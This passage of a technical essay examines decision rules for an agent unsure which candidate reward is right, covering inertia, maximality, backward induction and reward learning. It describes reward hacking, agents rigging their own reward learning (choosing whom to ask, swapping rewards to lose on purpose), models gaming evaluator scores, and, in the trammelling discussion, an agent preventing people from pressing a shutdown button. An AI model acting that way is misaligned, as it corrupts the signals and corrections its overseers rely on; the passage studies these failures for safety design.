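If the agent keeps comparing every act with Leave even after it has moved, it is protected from falling below Leave but can lose the gains it has made since. This rule lets the agent switch from Compress to the act scoring (1, 8). It also lets the agent switch again to an act scoring (1.5, 0.5), which is better than Leave but worse than Compress under both candidates.

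### Offers the agent should have foreseen

Inertia is easiest to defend when offers come as a surprise. Bewley gives an insurance example in which treating a possible offer as a surprise leads to a worse plan. A person spends money now and later, and spending *x* in either period gives utility log(1 + *x*). Later income will be 3 in a bad state and 5 in a good one, and the person can borrow against it without interest. The probability of the bad state lies between 1/6 and 1/3. The person thinks it possible but unlikely that, before the state becomes known, an insurer will offer 2 units of money in the bad state in exchange for 1 unit in the good state.

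If the person ignores the offer and plans with a probability of 1/3, the best plan is to borrow 2. That leaves 1 to spend later in the bad state and 3 in the good one. No other plan is better under every probability, as long as insurance is unavailable. If the insurer then makes the offer, buying a little insurance is worthwhile at a probability of 1/3 but not at 1/6, so under inertia the person refuses.

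Now suppose the person borrows slightly more at the start and plans to buy insurance worth the same amount in the bad state if the offer comes. The table gives the change in expected utility per extra unit, for very small changes.

| Change to the original plan | Bad state has probability 1/6 | Bad state has probability 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrow no more, buy insurance when offered | −1/48 | +1/12 |
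| Borrow more, and no offer comes | +1/24 | 0 |
| Borrow more, and buy insurance when offered | +1/48 | +1/12 |

The changes are linear in the probability of the bad state, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range. If the offer comes with probability *α* > 0, the adjusted plan gains *α*/12 when the probability of the bad state is 1/3, and more than zero everywhere else in the range. The original plan is therefore worse under every probability in the set, however small *α* is.

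The person could not have fixed this later by applying inertia more carefully, because the mistake was borrowing too little at the start. Bewley considers restricting people to plans that are best at some probability strictly inside the range, since ignoring a sufficiently unlikely offer can then be rational. He rejects the restriction because it may conflict with inertia. Sometimes the only undominated plan that improves on the default is best at a probability close to the edge of the range.

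An archive agent that expects a better compression program next month should likewise take that program into account before doing anything hard to reverse. It doesn't have to foresee every new option, but a designer who justifies inertia by calling new options surprises should check that they are in fact unexpected.

### The committee that vetoes good trades

The same questions have come up in a dispute about whether an advanced AI system could keep incomplete preferences. John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* discusses systems that never make a losing series of trades but don't maximise a single utility function. It proposes modelling them as committees of subagents, each with its own utility function. A committee changes what it has only if every member approves. This is inertia, with subagents in place of candidate rewards and whatever the committee has now as the default.

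Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee passes up gains it could secure through a contract among its members. Their interest came partly from Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on incomplete preferences. In their example, David and John share a pizza and get three offers to swap it for one with a different, randomly chosen topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping. The table shows their utilities and the chance of ending with each topping, assuming that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings.

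| Topping | David | John | With vetoes | With the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 57.8% | 57.8% |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Under the contract, John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability that keeps anchovy as likely as before. With these offers, that probability is 2/3. The only effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which raises each person's expected utility by about 0.047.

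This doesn't contradict the earlier result that inertia always ends with a maximal act among those offered. In any single run, David and John never end up with a pizza worse for both than one they refused. The loss appears only when they compare whole policies before the offers arrive. The contract also makes them better off only on average. If they exchange mushroom for anchovy and no further offer suits them, John is worse off than if he had kept his veto.

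Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this. They call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. They argue that such an agent can add preferences, at random if necessary, to move some of the probability of A to B. Once no such triple remains, a utility function can describe the agent's preferences. They conclude that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others.

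The archive contains such a triple, with the poorer compression as A, Compress as B and Duplicate as C. Suppose an agent manages many archives, some of which use the poorer program and can switch only to Duplicate, while others hold duplicates and can switch only to Compress. An agent following inertia refuses every switch. A switch to Duplicate changes the scores by (−9, 9.5) and a switch to Compress changes them by (10, −9), so making one switch of each kind would raise the total scores by (1, 0.5).

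The gain depends on the ratio of the two kinds of switch. If the agent makes *r* switches to Duplicate for each switch to Compress, the total change is (10 − 9*r*, 9.5*r* − 9). Both numbers are positive only when *r* is between about 0.95 and 1.11. An agent that doesn't know how often each opportunity arises can't be sure of staying in this range, so it can't unanimously prefer the contract to its vetoes. If both opportunities arise at the same time, it can approve them in pairs, as it did with the logs and the copies. If they arise at different times, it has to make one switch and hope that the other becomes possible. And if the archives have different owners, each switch leaves somebody 9 points worse off under one of the candidates.

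Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the subagents agree about the likely offers. If they disagree, there may be no contract that both find attractive, though bets or insurance between them might help. They also point out that the subagents, oddly, plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This makes more sense if a designer or the training process fixes the agent's policy in advance.

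### Remembering what was available

When Wentworth and Lorell say an agent has no preference between two options, they mean it will not exchange either for the other. In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth observes that Thornley and Petersen instead mean that the agent may choose either. On that reading, the veto causes the loss in the pizza example, and an agent can drop the veto without completing its preferences. It could make the same exchanges that the contract requires and still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy.

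Free choice without memory allowed the agent to go from Compress to the poorer program, so free choice needs a further restriction. Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent identifies which available plans its preferences permit. It may pick any of these that was never worse than another plan available at the time. Strong maximality refines maximality by also removing any option that the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed.

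When the agent reaches Duplicate, the rule still allows it to stay there but not to take the poorer program, because Compress was available earlier and is better than that program under both candidates. The agent therefore has to remember Compress, even though it can no longer choose it.

Petersen proves several results about agents that follow this rule, assuming that an agent's preferences are stable and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, and that its probabilities are precise. The archive agent meets these conditions if it can predict the effects of its acts.

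- If the agent knows every choice it will face and what each leads to, it can reach all the options that are strongly maximal at the start, and no others.
- Similar consistency holds when chance events intervene, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them.
- If the agent works backwards from its last choice, the result holds even without that proviso. Strong maximality alone, without the added memory, does not guarantee it.

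An agent with this kind of foresight would also give up the vetoes in the pizza example. If David and John both give up these vetoes, without randomising, David's expected utility rises from 3.23 to 3.25 and John's from 3.23 to 3.34. Keeping them is therefore worse for both, and a rule that compares whole policies excludes that policy. Petersen thus agrees with Wentworth and Lorell that a far-sighted agent would not keep these vetoes. They disagree about whether an agent that gives them up has completed its preferences.

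The next table compares four rules on the archive examples. The agent foresees the offers in the first two columns of results, but not the act scoring (1, 8). It starts from Leave for the logs and from Compress for the rest.

| Rule | Delete logs, copy records | Offers of Duplicate, then the poorer program | Surprise offer of (1, 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximality at each step, without memory or foresight | Any combination | Any of the three | Either |
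| Inertia at each step | Neither | Compress | Compress |
| Inertia over whole plans | Both | Compress | Compress |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Either or both | Compress or Duplicate | Either |

Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents the agent from wasting gains, but it gives no candidate a veto. It allows the agent to delete the logs and stop at (3, −1), or to switch from Compress to Delete, which scores −8 under records kept. For a designer who wants a veto, inertia over whole plans gives the best results in the table, although it still depends on the order of surprise offers.

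Memory can gradually narrow the agent's choices. At Duplicate, the agent has no preference between staying and taking the poorer program, but it must stay because of its earlier choices. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the agent prefers Duplicate. Petersen calls this narrowing trammelling and asks whether it could eventually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. If unforeseen choices bring no new outcomes, trammelling never occurs. If they do, the agent remains free to choose at least one option from every class of mutually comparable options.

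The second of these results assumes that comparability is transitive, which is doubtful for an agent with a default. Compress is comparable with Leave, and Leave is comparable with the act scoring (1, 8), but Compress is not comparable with that act. Transitivity fails in this way whenever two incomparable acts both improve on one default, which is usual under inertia. Another of Petersen's results assumes only that preferences are transitive and that there are no chance events. Under these assumptions, the agent remains free to choose among available options that are incomparable with each other and not worse than anything it could have had.

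Wentworth objected in the discussion that the rule moves the narrowing to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In the shutdown problem, the agent could pick a plan in which nobody presses the button and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen replied that several plans were permissible when the agent chose, and that it might choose differently if it faced the same options again. The article compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option.

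This answers the claim that the agent has completed its preferences, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would resist correction. Petersen agreed that permissibility at the start is not enough to settle that. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions, and at the time of the discussion Petersen had not analysed an agent that met all of them. In the archive, owners who try to change the plan halfway care more about how the agent reacts now than about whether it might have chosen another plan at the start.

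### Planning backwards

Comparing whole plans soon becomes impractical because their number grows quickly. Backward induction avoids listing them all. The agent starts with the last decisions, drops the options that its rule forbids there, and carries the rest back to the previous decision.

When an agent plans backwards from the last decision using one fixed weighting, it usually keeps a single option at each decision point. Under maximality or E-admissibility, it may have to keep several. In the algorithm that Kikuti and colleagues describe, wherever chance determines which decision comes next, the agent keeps every combination of the options that remain at those decisions. If there are three possible next decisions and two options remain at each, it keeps eight combinations.

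*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) illustrates this with a walker who may buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. Taking the waterproof is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The walker has six possible plans, four of which involve buying the newspaper. Under every probability in the set, taking the waterproof is better after a forecast of rain, and leaving it is better after a dry forecast. This rules out all but one of the newspaper plans, so the walker has three plans to compare at the start. With a single probability distribution, buying the newspaper is best if it costs less than 1.2. With the set, the walker must buy it if it costs less than 0.58 and must not buy it if it costs more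 than 1.58. Between those prices, all three plans are permitted.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that, under maximality or E-admissibility, backward induction permits exactly the same plans as comparing all the plans at the start, provided that every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability. For maximality, the main reason is that a plan can't be maximal if it includes an option *y* at a later decision where another option *x* is unanimously preferred. Replacing *y* with *x* would improve the plan by the probability of reaching that decision times the lead of *x* over *y*, which is positive under every distribution. The agent therefore loses nothing by dropping *y* early.

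The full weight set breaks the assumption of positive probability because it includes weightings that give a candidate no weight. Suppose the agent can ask the owners which candidate is right without losing any reward. One plan is to delete if they answer "free space" and duplicate if they answer "records kept", which scores (10, 10). Another is to compress if they answer "free space" and duplicate otherwise, which scores (2, 10). The two plans tie when all the weight is on records kept, so a comparison of whole plans leaves both maximal and even E-admissible. Backward induction drops the second plan because Delete is better than Compress after the answer "free space". This difference disappears if the agent first removes every plan for which some other plan does at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one, or if each candidate must have at least a small positive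 weight.

The worst-case rule can fail even when no weights are zero. Kikuti and colleagues adapt an example from Seidenfeld about an event whose probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A person can pay 0.35 to see a fair coin tossed, and then either take a sure payment of about 0.4 or bet 1 unit on whether the event happens. Betting on the event after heads and against it after tails has an expected payoff of 0.5, whatever the event's probability, so this plan is worth 0.15 after the fee. Once the coin has landed, however, either bet has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.25, so the worst-case rule takes the sure payment. A person who foresees this values the option at 0.05. They therefore choose another bet, available at the start and worth 0.1, which is worth 0.05 less than the plan under every probability.

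Maximality and E-admissibility keep the better plan. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, solve a variant in which the coin's probability is also uncertain, between 0.4 and 0.5. Of the twelve plans, eight are maximal and four are E-admissible. Both sets include the plan of betting on the event after one result and against it after the other.

Applying inertia at each step has the same weakness as the worst-case rule. An agent that works backwards through the log example with inertia drops the plan that scores (2, 2) before comparing it with Leave. To keep such plans, it should use maximality for the backward steps and apply inertia only at the end, to the whole plans that remain.

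Even when the two methods agree at the start, the agent shouldn't discard its list and recompute it later. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, give an example with two utility functions. An agent can take an option that scores (2, 2), or go on to a choice between (3, −3) and (1, 1). The plan that ends at (1, 1) is not permitted, because (2, 2) is better under both functions. But if the agent goes on and then reapplies its rule, (1, 1) becomes permitted, just as the poorer program did after Duplicate. They show that such an example exists for every rule that doesn't rank all the options completely.

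*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) explains that when backward induction works, every plan permitted at the start continues with choices that are still permitted later. The agent therefore never has to abandon a good plan, but extra options appear when it forgets what it passed up. It can avoid them by storing the plans that survived and choosing only among their continuations.

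## Keeping the rule usable as options and candidates multiply

An environment is open-ended if new acts, new kinds of outcome and new candidate rewards keep appearing. Each of these changes the archive's table of scores. A new file format adds a row. A complaint may add a column by drawing attention to something that never varied in training. A new kind of outcome can split a column. For example, if the archive starts to hold images that a program can regenerate on request, "records kept" becomes two rewards, only one of which counts such an image as kept after it is deleted.

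Optimisation also introduces new acts. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training a language model against a learned reward moves it towards answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. A reward that predicts that data well may be unreliable on these answers.

### What a new candidate or a new act changes

Suppose somebody complains that many of the old files contain personal details. A privacy reward also fits the training examples, because none of the merged files contained personal details. Under this reward, deleting the old files is good, duplicating them is bad, and compressing them is slightly bad because it makes them last longer.

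| Act | Free space | Records kept | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 10 | −8 | 6 |
| Duplicate | −8 | 10 | −6 |
| Compress | 2 | 1 | −1 |

With the full weight set and Leave as the default, Compress no longer passes the veto rule, and neither does anything else. Maximality now permits all four acts, including Leave, which it used to exclude because Compress was better under both candidates.

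This holds in general with the full weight set. A new candidate can only remove acts from those that pass the veto, since each act must pass one more test. Adding a candidate never shrinks the permitted set under maximality or E-admissibility, because removing weightings never enlarges it.

A new act can let maximality exclude Leave again. If the agent learns to encrypt the files as it compresses them, and this scores (1, 0.5, 3), the new act scores higher than Leave under all three candidates.

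The timing of the complaint also matters. If it arrives after the agent has compressed the files, Compress is already the default. Going back to Leave would lose points under the two older candidates, so inertia keeps the agent at Compress, even though Compress now scores −1 for privacy.

Acts that every candidate approves can quickly become rare as candidates are added. As a toy example, suppose each candidate approves 90% of acts. The table gives the share that all of them approve, first if their verdicts are independent, and then if they all give the same verdict on half of the acts and judge the rest independently.

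| Candidates | Independent verdicts | Shared verdict on half of the acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12.2% | 51.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 45.0% |

With twenty candidates whose verdicts are independent, the agent needs about 8 new acts for each one that passes. It needs about 194 with fifty candidates and nearly 38,000 with a hundred. It needs far fewer if the verdicts are correlated, but this is partly because each extra candidate then adds less protection.

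Maximality fails in the opposite direction, by permitting too many acts. Suppose 1,000 acts have independent random scores under twenty candidates. A veto rule would permit almost none of them, but maximality permits nearly all. One act beats another under all twenty candidates with a probability of about one in a million, so the chance that any of the other 999 excludes a given act is below 0.1%.

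### When some change improves every candidate

Real candidates are not random, and Gordan's theorem, which the mathematician Paul Gordan published in 1873, gives an exact condition for when they leave room for joint improvement. Suppose each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, such as gigabytes freed and records saved. Candidate *i* is then a list of numbers *r*ᵢ, one for each feature. A change *x* in the features alters its score by *r*ᵢ · *x*, the sum of the products. Exactly one of the following is true:

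- Some change *x* improves every candidate, so that *r*ᵢ · *x* > 0 for all *i*.
- The candidates cancel: there are non-negative weights *y*ᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of *y*ᵢ*r*ᵢ is zero in every feature.

They can't both be true, because a change that improved every candidate would make the weighted sum of the improvements positive, but that sum is zero if the candidates cancel. One of them must be true, which we can show by treating the lists *r*ᵢ as points and looking at all their blends. If the origin is a blend, the candidates cancel. Otherwise, let *x* be the blend closest to the origin. For every candidate, *r*ᵢ · *x* is at least the squared length of *x*, since otherwise a small step from *x* towards *r*ᵢ would give a blend closer to the origin. So *x* is a change that improves every candidate.

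Suppose one candidate gives 10 points for each merge of damaged copies and 1 point for each file made public. Another also gives 10 for each merge but subtracts 1 for each file made public. Both fit the training examples, in which nobody made a file public. Written as lists, they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which do not cancel because a merge raises the score under both. More generally, candidates can't cancel if some change in training was a strict improvement under every one of them.

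But the agent may no longer be able to make that change. Once it has merged every damaged copy, only the second feature can vary. On that feature the candidates are 1 and −1, a reward and its negative, so they cancel under equal weights. Any change in what is public raises one and lowers the other. Adding candidates doesn't help, because the pair still cancels when the others get zero weight. Under the strict veto rule, the agent never leaves its default again. The weaker condition, which accepts ties as long as at least one candidate gains, still allows improvements that don't change public access.

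Gordan's theorem assumes that the agent can change the features in every direction. When it can't, the candidates can block all improvement without cancelling. This happens whenever some weighting of the candidates gives no feasible change a positive score, which is the condition for an E-admissible default in the earlier theorem on randomising. For example, rewards for free space and for records kept do not cancel. But if every feasible change loses at least one point of either for each point it gains of the other, equal weights give no feasible change a positive score.

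When acts are indivisible, a lottery over them can pass even if no single act does. This happens in the table with the privacy reward, where a lottery with a 52% chance of Delete and a 48% chance of Duplicate has expected scores of 1.36, 0.64 and 0.24. A designer who requires approval of each act that a lottery might select gives up this improvement.

The number of features matters as much as the number of candidates. If no candidate's list is a weighted sum of the others', the lists never cancel. For lists that point in random directions, Wendel's theorem gives the chance that some change is an improvement under every candidate. With ten features, that chance is one half for twenty candidates and about five in a million for fifty. With fifty features, fifty random candidates practically always share an improvement. New features, and acts that can change them separately, therefore help preserve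 unanimity.

### Candidates that disagree somewhere

A designer has little room to avoid the problem by choosing candidates that never disagree. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it scores all policies the same.

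The proof is short if a policy may depend on the past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never disagree. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives policies at every level between worst and best. Any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures under the first reward, and the same as a possibly different mixture under the second. If the two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. So the two mixtures are the same, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

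Their example of a cleaning robot shows the effect of randomising. One reward gives a point for each of three rooms cleaned, and another leaves out the kitchen. If the robot doesn't randomise which rooms it cleans, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. But suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The attic-only policy scores 1 under both rewards. The other scores 1.9 under the full reward and 0.9 under the reduced one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

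Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies can restore agreement. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, for any reward there is a different, non-trivial reward that never conflicts with it on that list. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't restore agreement.

An agent may still be able to improve on its default when the candidate rewards disagree about one pair of policies. A robot that now cleans nothing, for example, does better under both rewards if it cleans the attic. Gordan's theorem also applies in Skalse and colleagues' setting if the default policy takes every action with positive probability. A policy's score is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, and from such a default the agent can adjust these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Some change then improves the score under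 both of two non-trivial candidate rewards unless they rank all policies in exactly opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the same point and proves, under its own assumptions, that a repaired reward and the true reward are not hackable when the only policies compared are the one optimised for the repaired reward and a reference policy. Inertia likewise needs agreement only about comparisons with the default.

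### Whether evidence shortens the list

Evidence that contradicts a candidate removes it, but if the agent starts from the full weight set, weaker evidence against a candidate may change nothing.

Let *w* be the probability that free space is the right reward, and suppose the owners make a remark that is twice as likely if it is. Bayes' rule turns *w* into 2*w*/(1 + *w*). This raises every value between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and the values still fill the whole range. However many such remarks the agent hears, it is left with the full weight set. Philosophers call this belief inertia, which is unrelated to Bewley's rule.

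Removing the extremes lets the agent learn. If *w* starts between 0.01 and 0.99, ten such remarks raise the lower end to about 0.91. If the lower end starts at 0.0001, the same remarks raise it only to about 0.09. So the designer's choice of initial minimum weight largely determines how much evidence the agent needs.

Learning can also widen a weight set, an effect called dilation. Suppose compression is unavailable and *w* is exactly 0.5, so Delete has an expected score of 1 and the agent prefers it to Leave. The agent then finds a note stating that the owners' priority is the same as last year's. It has no idea what last year's priority was and knows only that the two years' priorities are independent. If *q* is the probability that last year's priority was space, Bayes' rule now gives *w* = *q*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A note stating that this year's priority is the opposite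 of last year's would give *w* = 1 − *q*. Either note makes Delete and Leave incomparable, so the agent knows beforehand that reading the note will stop the deletion.

An agent that approves whole plans can avoid this. Before it reads the note, the plan to delete whatever the note contains has an expected score of 1 for every value of *q*. But after reading the note, the agent has to carry out the plan even though its new weightings no longer support doing so, which will look odd to the owners.

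Some ambiguity remains whatever the agent observes. Developers usually train reward models, which score a language model's answers, on human choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the predicted choices stay the same if any amount that depends only on the prompt is added to the scores. Even infinite data can't determine that amount under the standard model of such choices.

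The added amount does no harm when an agent is choosing between answers to one prompt, because inertia uses only differences from the default and the amount cancels. It matters when the agent's acts affect which prompts it will receive. An agent that can steer a conversation towards easier questions has to compare a good answer to one question with a good answer to another, and the choices don't show how they compare.

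### Agents that influence which candidates survive

An agent whose own acts affect the evidence may shorten the list of candidate rewards in the wrong way. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever reward the parent names. The banker's reward gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask.

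Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can shift the average reward function it will learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the agent a point under both rewards. An agent that maximises whichever reward it ends up learning still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points from doing so and only 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is worse than asking him under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when the agent's best policy accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind under every reward, perhaps after the rewards are suitably relabelled.

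Fixing the average is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for the two sides, so that it is rewarded for losing, but it cannot change which side it plays. Each reward is still equally likely, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

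Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, training each agent 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent learned from whichever parent it reached first. The counterfactual agent learned from the answer it would have received if it had gone straight to the mother. Agents lost 0.1 points for each step.

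| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother and asks her, even though it already knows what she will answer. In the second row, it asks nobody, because staying undecided lets it count half of the banker's reward.

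The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone has to specify in advance a default policy that defines what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Owners who want to add candidates later have to accept some of this risk.

Maximality and inertia remove part of the problem if the agent scores every plan under each candidate on its current list. Asking the mother, which carries a penalty, is then worse under both rewards, so it isn't maximal. Now suppose one archive owner will always answer "space". Because the answer doesn't depend on which reward is right, the plan to ask this owner and then delete the files scores 10 under free space and −8 under records kept, so it fails the veto. It would pass only if the agent first took records kept off the list and then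 judged the deletion on its own.

### Agreement among learned rewards

Experiments show that candidate reward models can score the same answers quite differently even when they are trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently and compared their scores on identical pairs of prompts and answers. The scores differed on all four benchmark sets, which covered chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some of this spread may be harmless, since models can learn different but equivalent scales, as Xu and colleagues note. Comparing the difference in score between two answers would remove that part.

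Agreement is a weaker signal than the toy figures suggest, because learned rewards share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average score from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising. In an average, one evaluator's high score can offset another's low one, so giving each evaluator a veto might have delayed the decline. A veto can't help when all the evaluators are wrong together, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even ensembles with different pretraining share some failures.

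Agreement that the agent itself produces is worth even less. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded a small model for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. After 846 training steps, the model gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated physics and chemistry questions and earned the full reward for both, although its reasoning contained the correct answers.

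Unanimity seems useful for filtering training data, where rejecting an item does little harm. *EARS* (2026) trains the component agents of a larger system to abstain from requests they can't handle. Adding corrections from the best single judge model raised the overall pass rate by 1.3% over human annotation alone. Adding only the corrections that four judges agreed on raised it by 4.5%.

### Dropping and outvoting candidates

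As evidence arrives, the agent can keep applying the plausibility cut-off that the designer used on the first list. It drops a candidate once the evidence is, say, 100 times as likely under some rival. This avoids belief inertia, because seven of the remarks that are twice as likely under a rival are enough to remove the candidate "records kept".

An agent that drops candidates risks dropping the true one. If each candidate gives the right probabilities for the evidence, the chance that one particular rival ever gets 100 times ahead of the truth is at most 1%. With fifty candidates there are 49 such rivals, so the total risk could be as high as 49%. Raising the ratio to 4,900 brings the bound back to 1%, and thirteen remarks that each favor one candidate over another by two to one are enough to reach that ratio. The agent should also store old evidence so that it can apply the same test to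 candidates it thinks of later.

Near-unanimity keeps every candidate but allows an act that a few of them reject. In the toy example with independent verdicts, 68% of acts pass under at least 18 of 20 candidates, compared with 12% under all 20. With 50 candidates, 62% pass under at least 45. The rule needs no common unit across candidates, but an act may do unlimited harm under the candidates that are overruled. The rule also counts near-copies of the same reward separately, which gives that reward extra weight that it wouldn't have under a strict veto.

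Letting the agent move whenever most candidates approve can even lead it in a circle. Suppose three candidates score act X (1, 2, 3), act Y (2, 3, 1) and act Z (3, 1, 2). Two of the three approve moving from X to Y, two approve Y to Z, and two approve Z back to X. If each move subtracts 0.1 points, the agent returns to X 0.3 points worse off under every candidate. Requiring 19 of 20 candidates to approve doesn't rule this out, though the circle then needs at least 20 acts. Comparing every act with one fixed default prevents circles, but it lets the agent lose gains it has already made.

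### Returning fewer acts

When maximality permits too many acts, a designer can cap the number the rule returns. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) give an example in which a program predicts which of three labels apply to an item, and maximality permits all eight possible predictions. They propose two rules that return at most *k* acts. Both are based on regret, which is the most the agent could lose by keeping one act instead of another.

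The minimax rule chooses a set containing one act with as little regret as possible towards everything left out. The maximin rule chooses a set so that, for each act left out, some act in the set has little regret towards it. If *k* is 1, the two rules are the same and return a maximal act. In the original archive with four acts and two candidates, they return Compress, whose greatest regret is 9, compared with 10 for Leave and 18 each for Delete and Duplicate.

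For larger *k*, the rules can return acts that are not maximal. Nakharutai and colleagues generated 500 problems with twenty acts, six of them maximal, and asked for six. The maximin rule returned exactly the maximal acts every time, and the minimax rule did so in 44% of cases. But the maximin rule involves an NP-complete problem, so it is practical mainly for small *k*, while the minimax rule is fast.

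Regret compares gains under different candidates, so it needs a common unit. If the designer counts records in units a tenth as large, the same rule with *k* = 1 returns Duplicate instead of Compress. A shorter list helps a person who has to review the options, but a bad result under one candidate is still not enough to rule an option out.

### Asking about the candidates that block

The agent can ask fewer questions by asking only about candidates that block an act. In the toy example with twenty independent candidates, 27% of acts are blocked by exactly one candidate, more than twice the share that pass, so settling a single candidate can unblock many acts. With fifty candidates, only 3% of acts are blocked by exactly one, which is a reason to ask early. When the candidates cancel, the agent should ask about those with positive weight in the cancellation. For the pair that disagree about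 public access, one question is enough.

Xu and colleagues tested targeted questions by having another model answer them instead of the owners. They trained a preference model to predict which of two answers is better, then sent the pairs it was least sure about to a slower, stronger judge. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, alongside the accuracy when the same number of pairs sent to the judge were chosen at random.

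| Pairs sent to the judge | Least certain pairs | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. At 24.1%, the run lasted 540 seconds, against 361 for random pairs and 1,113 for asking about every pair. The measure of uncertainty was roughly a pair's distance from the training data, not disagreement among candidates. Disagreement may be a poorer guide. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which choosing questions by the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models worked no better than choosing them at random.

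*SafeCommit* (2026) combines a unanimity rule with tests for agents that are unsure what situation they are in. The agent acts only if it can certify some act as safe in every situation it still considers possible. Otherwise it runs the most informative test available and checks again. If no test is informative enough, it defers, escalates or abstains, and if it runs out of budget, it takes a conservative fallback. The same loop would work with candidate rewards in place of situations, but the designer would still have to supply a default to serve as the fallback.
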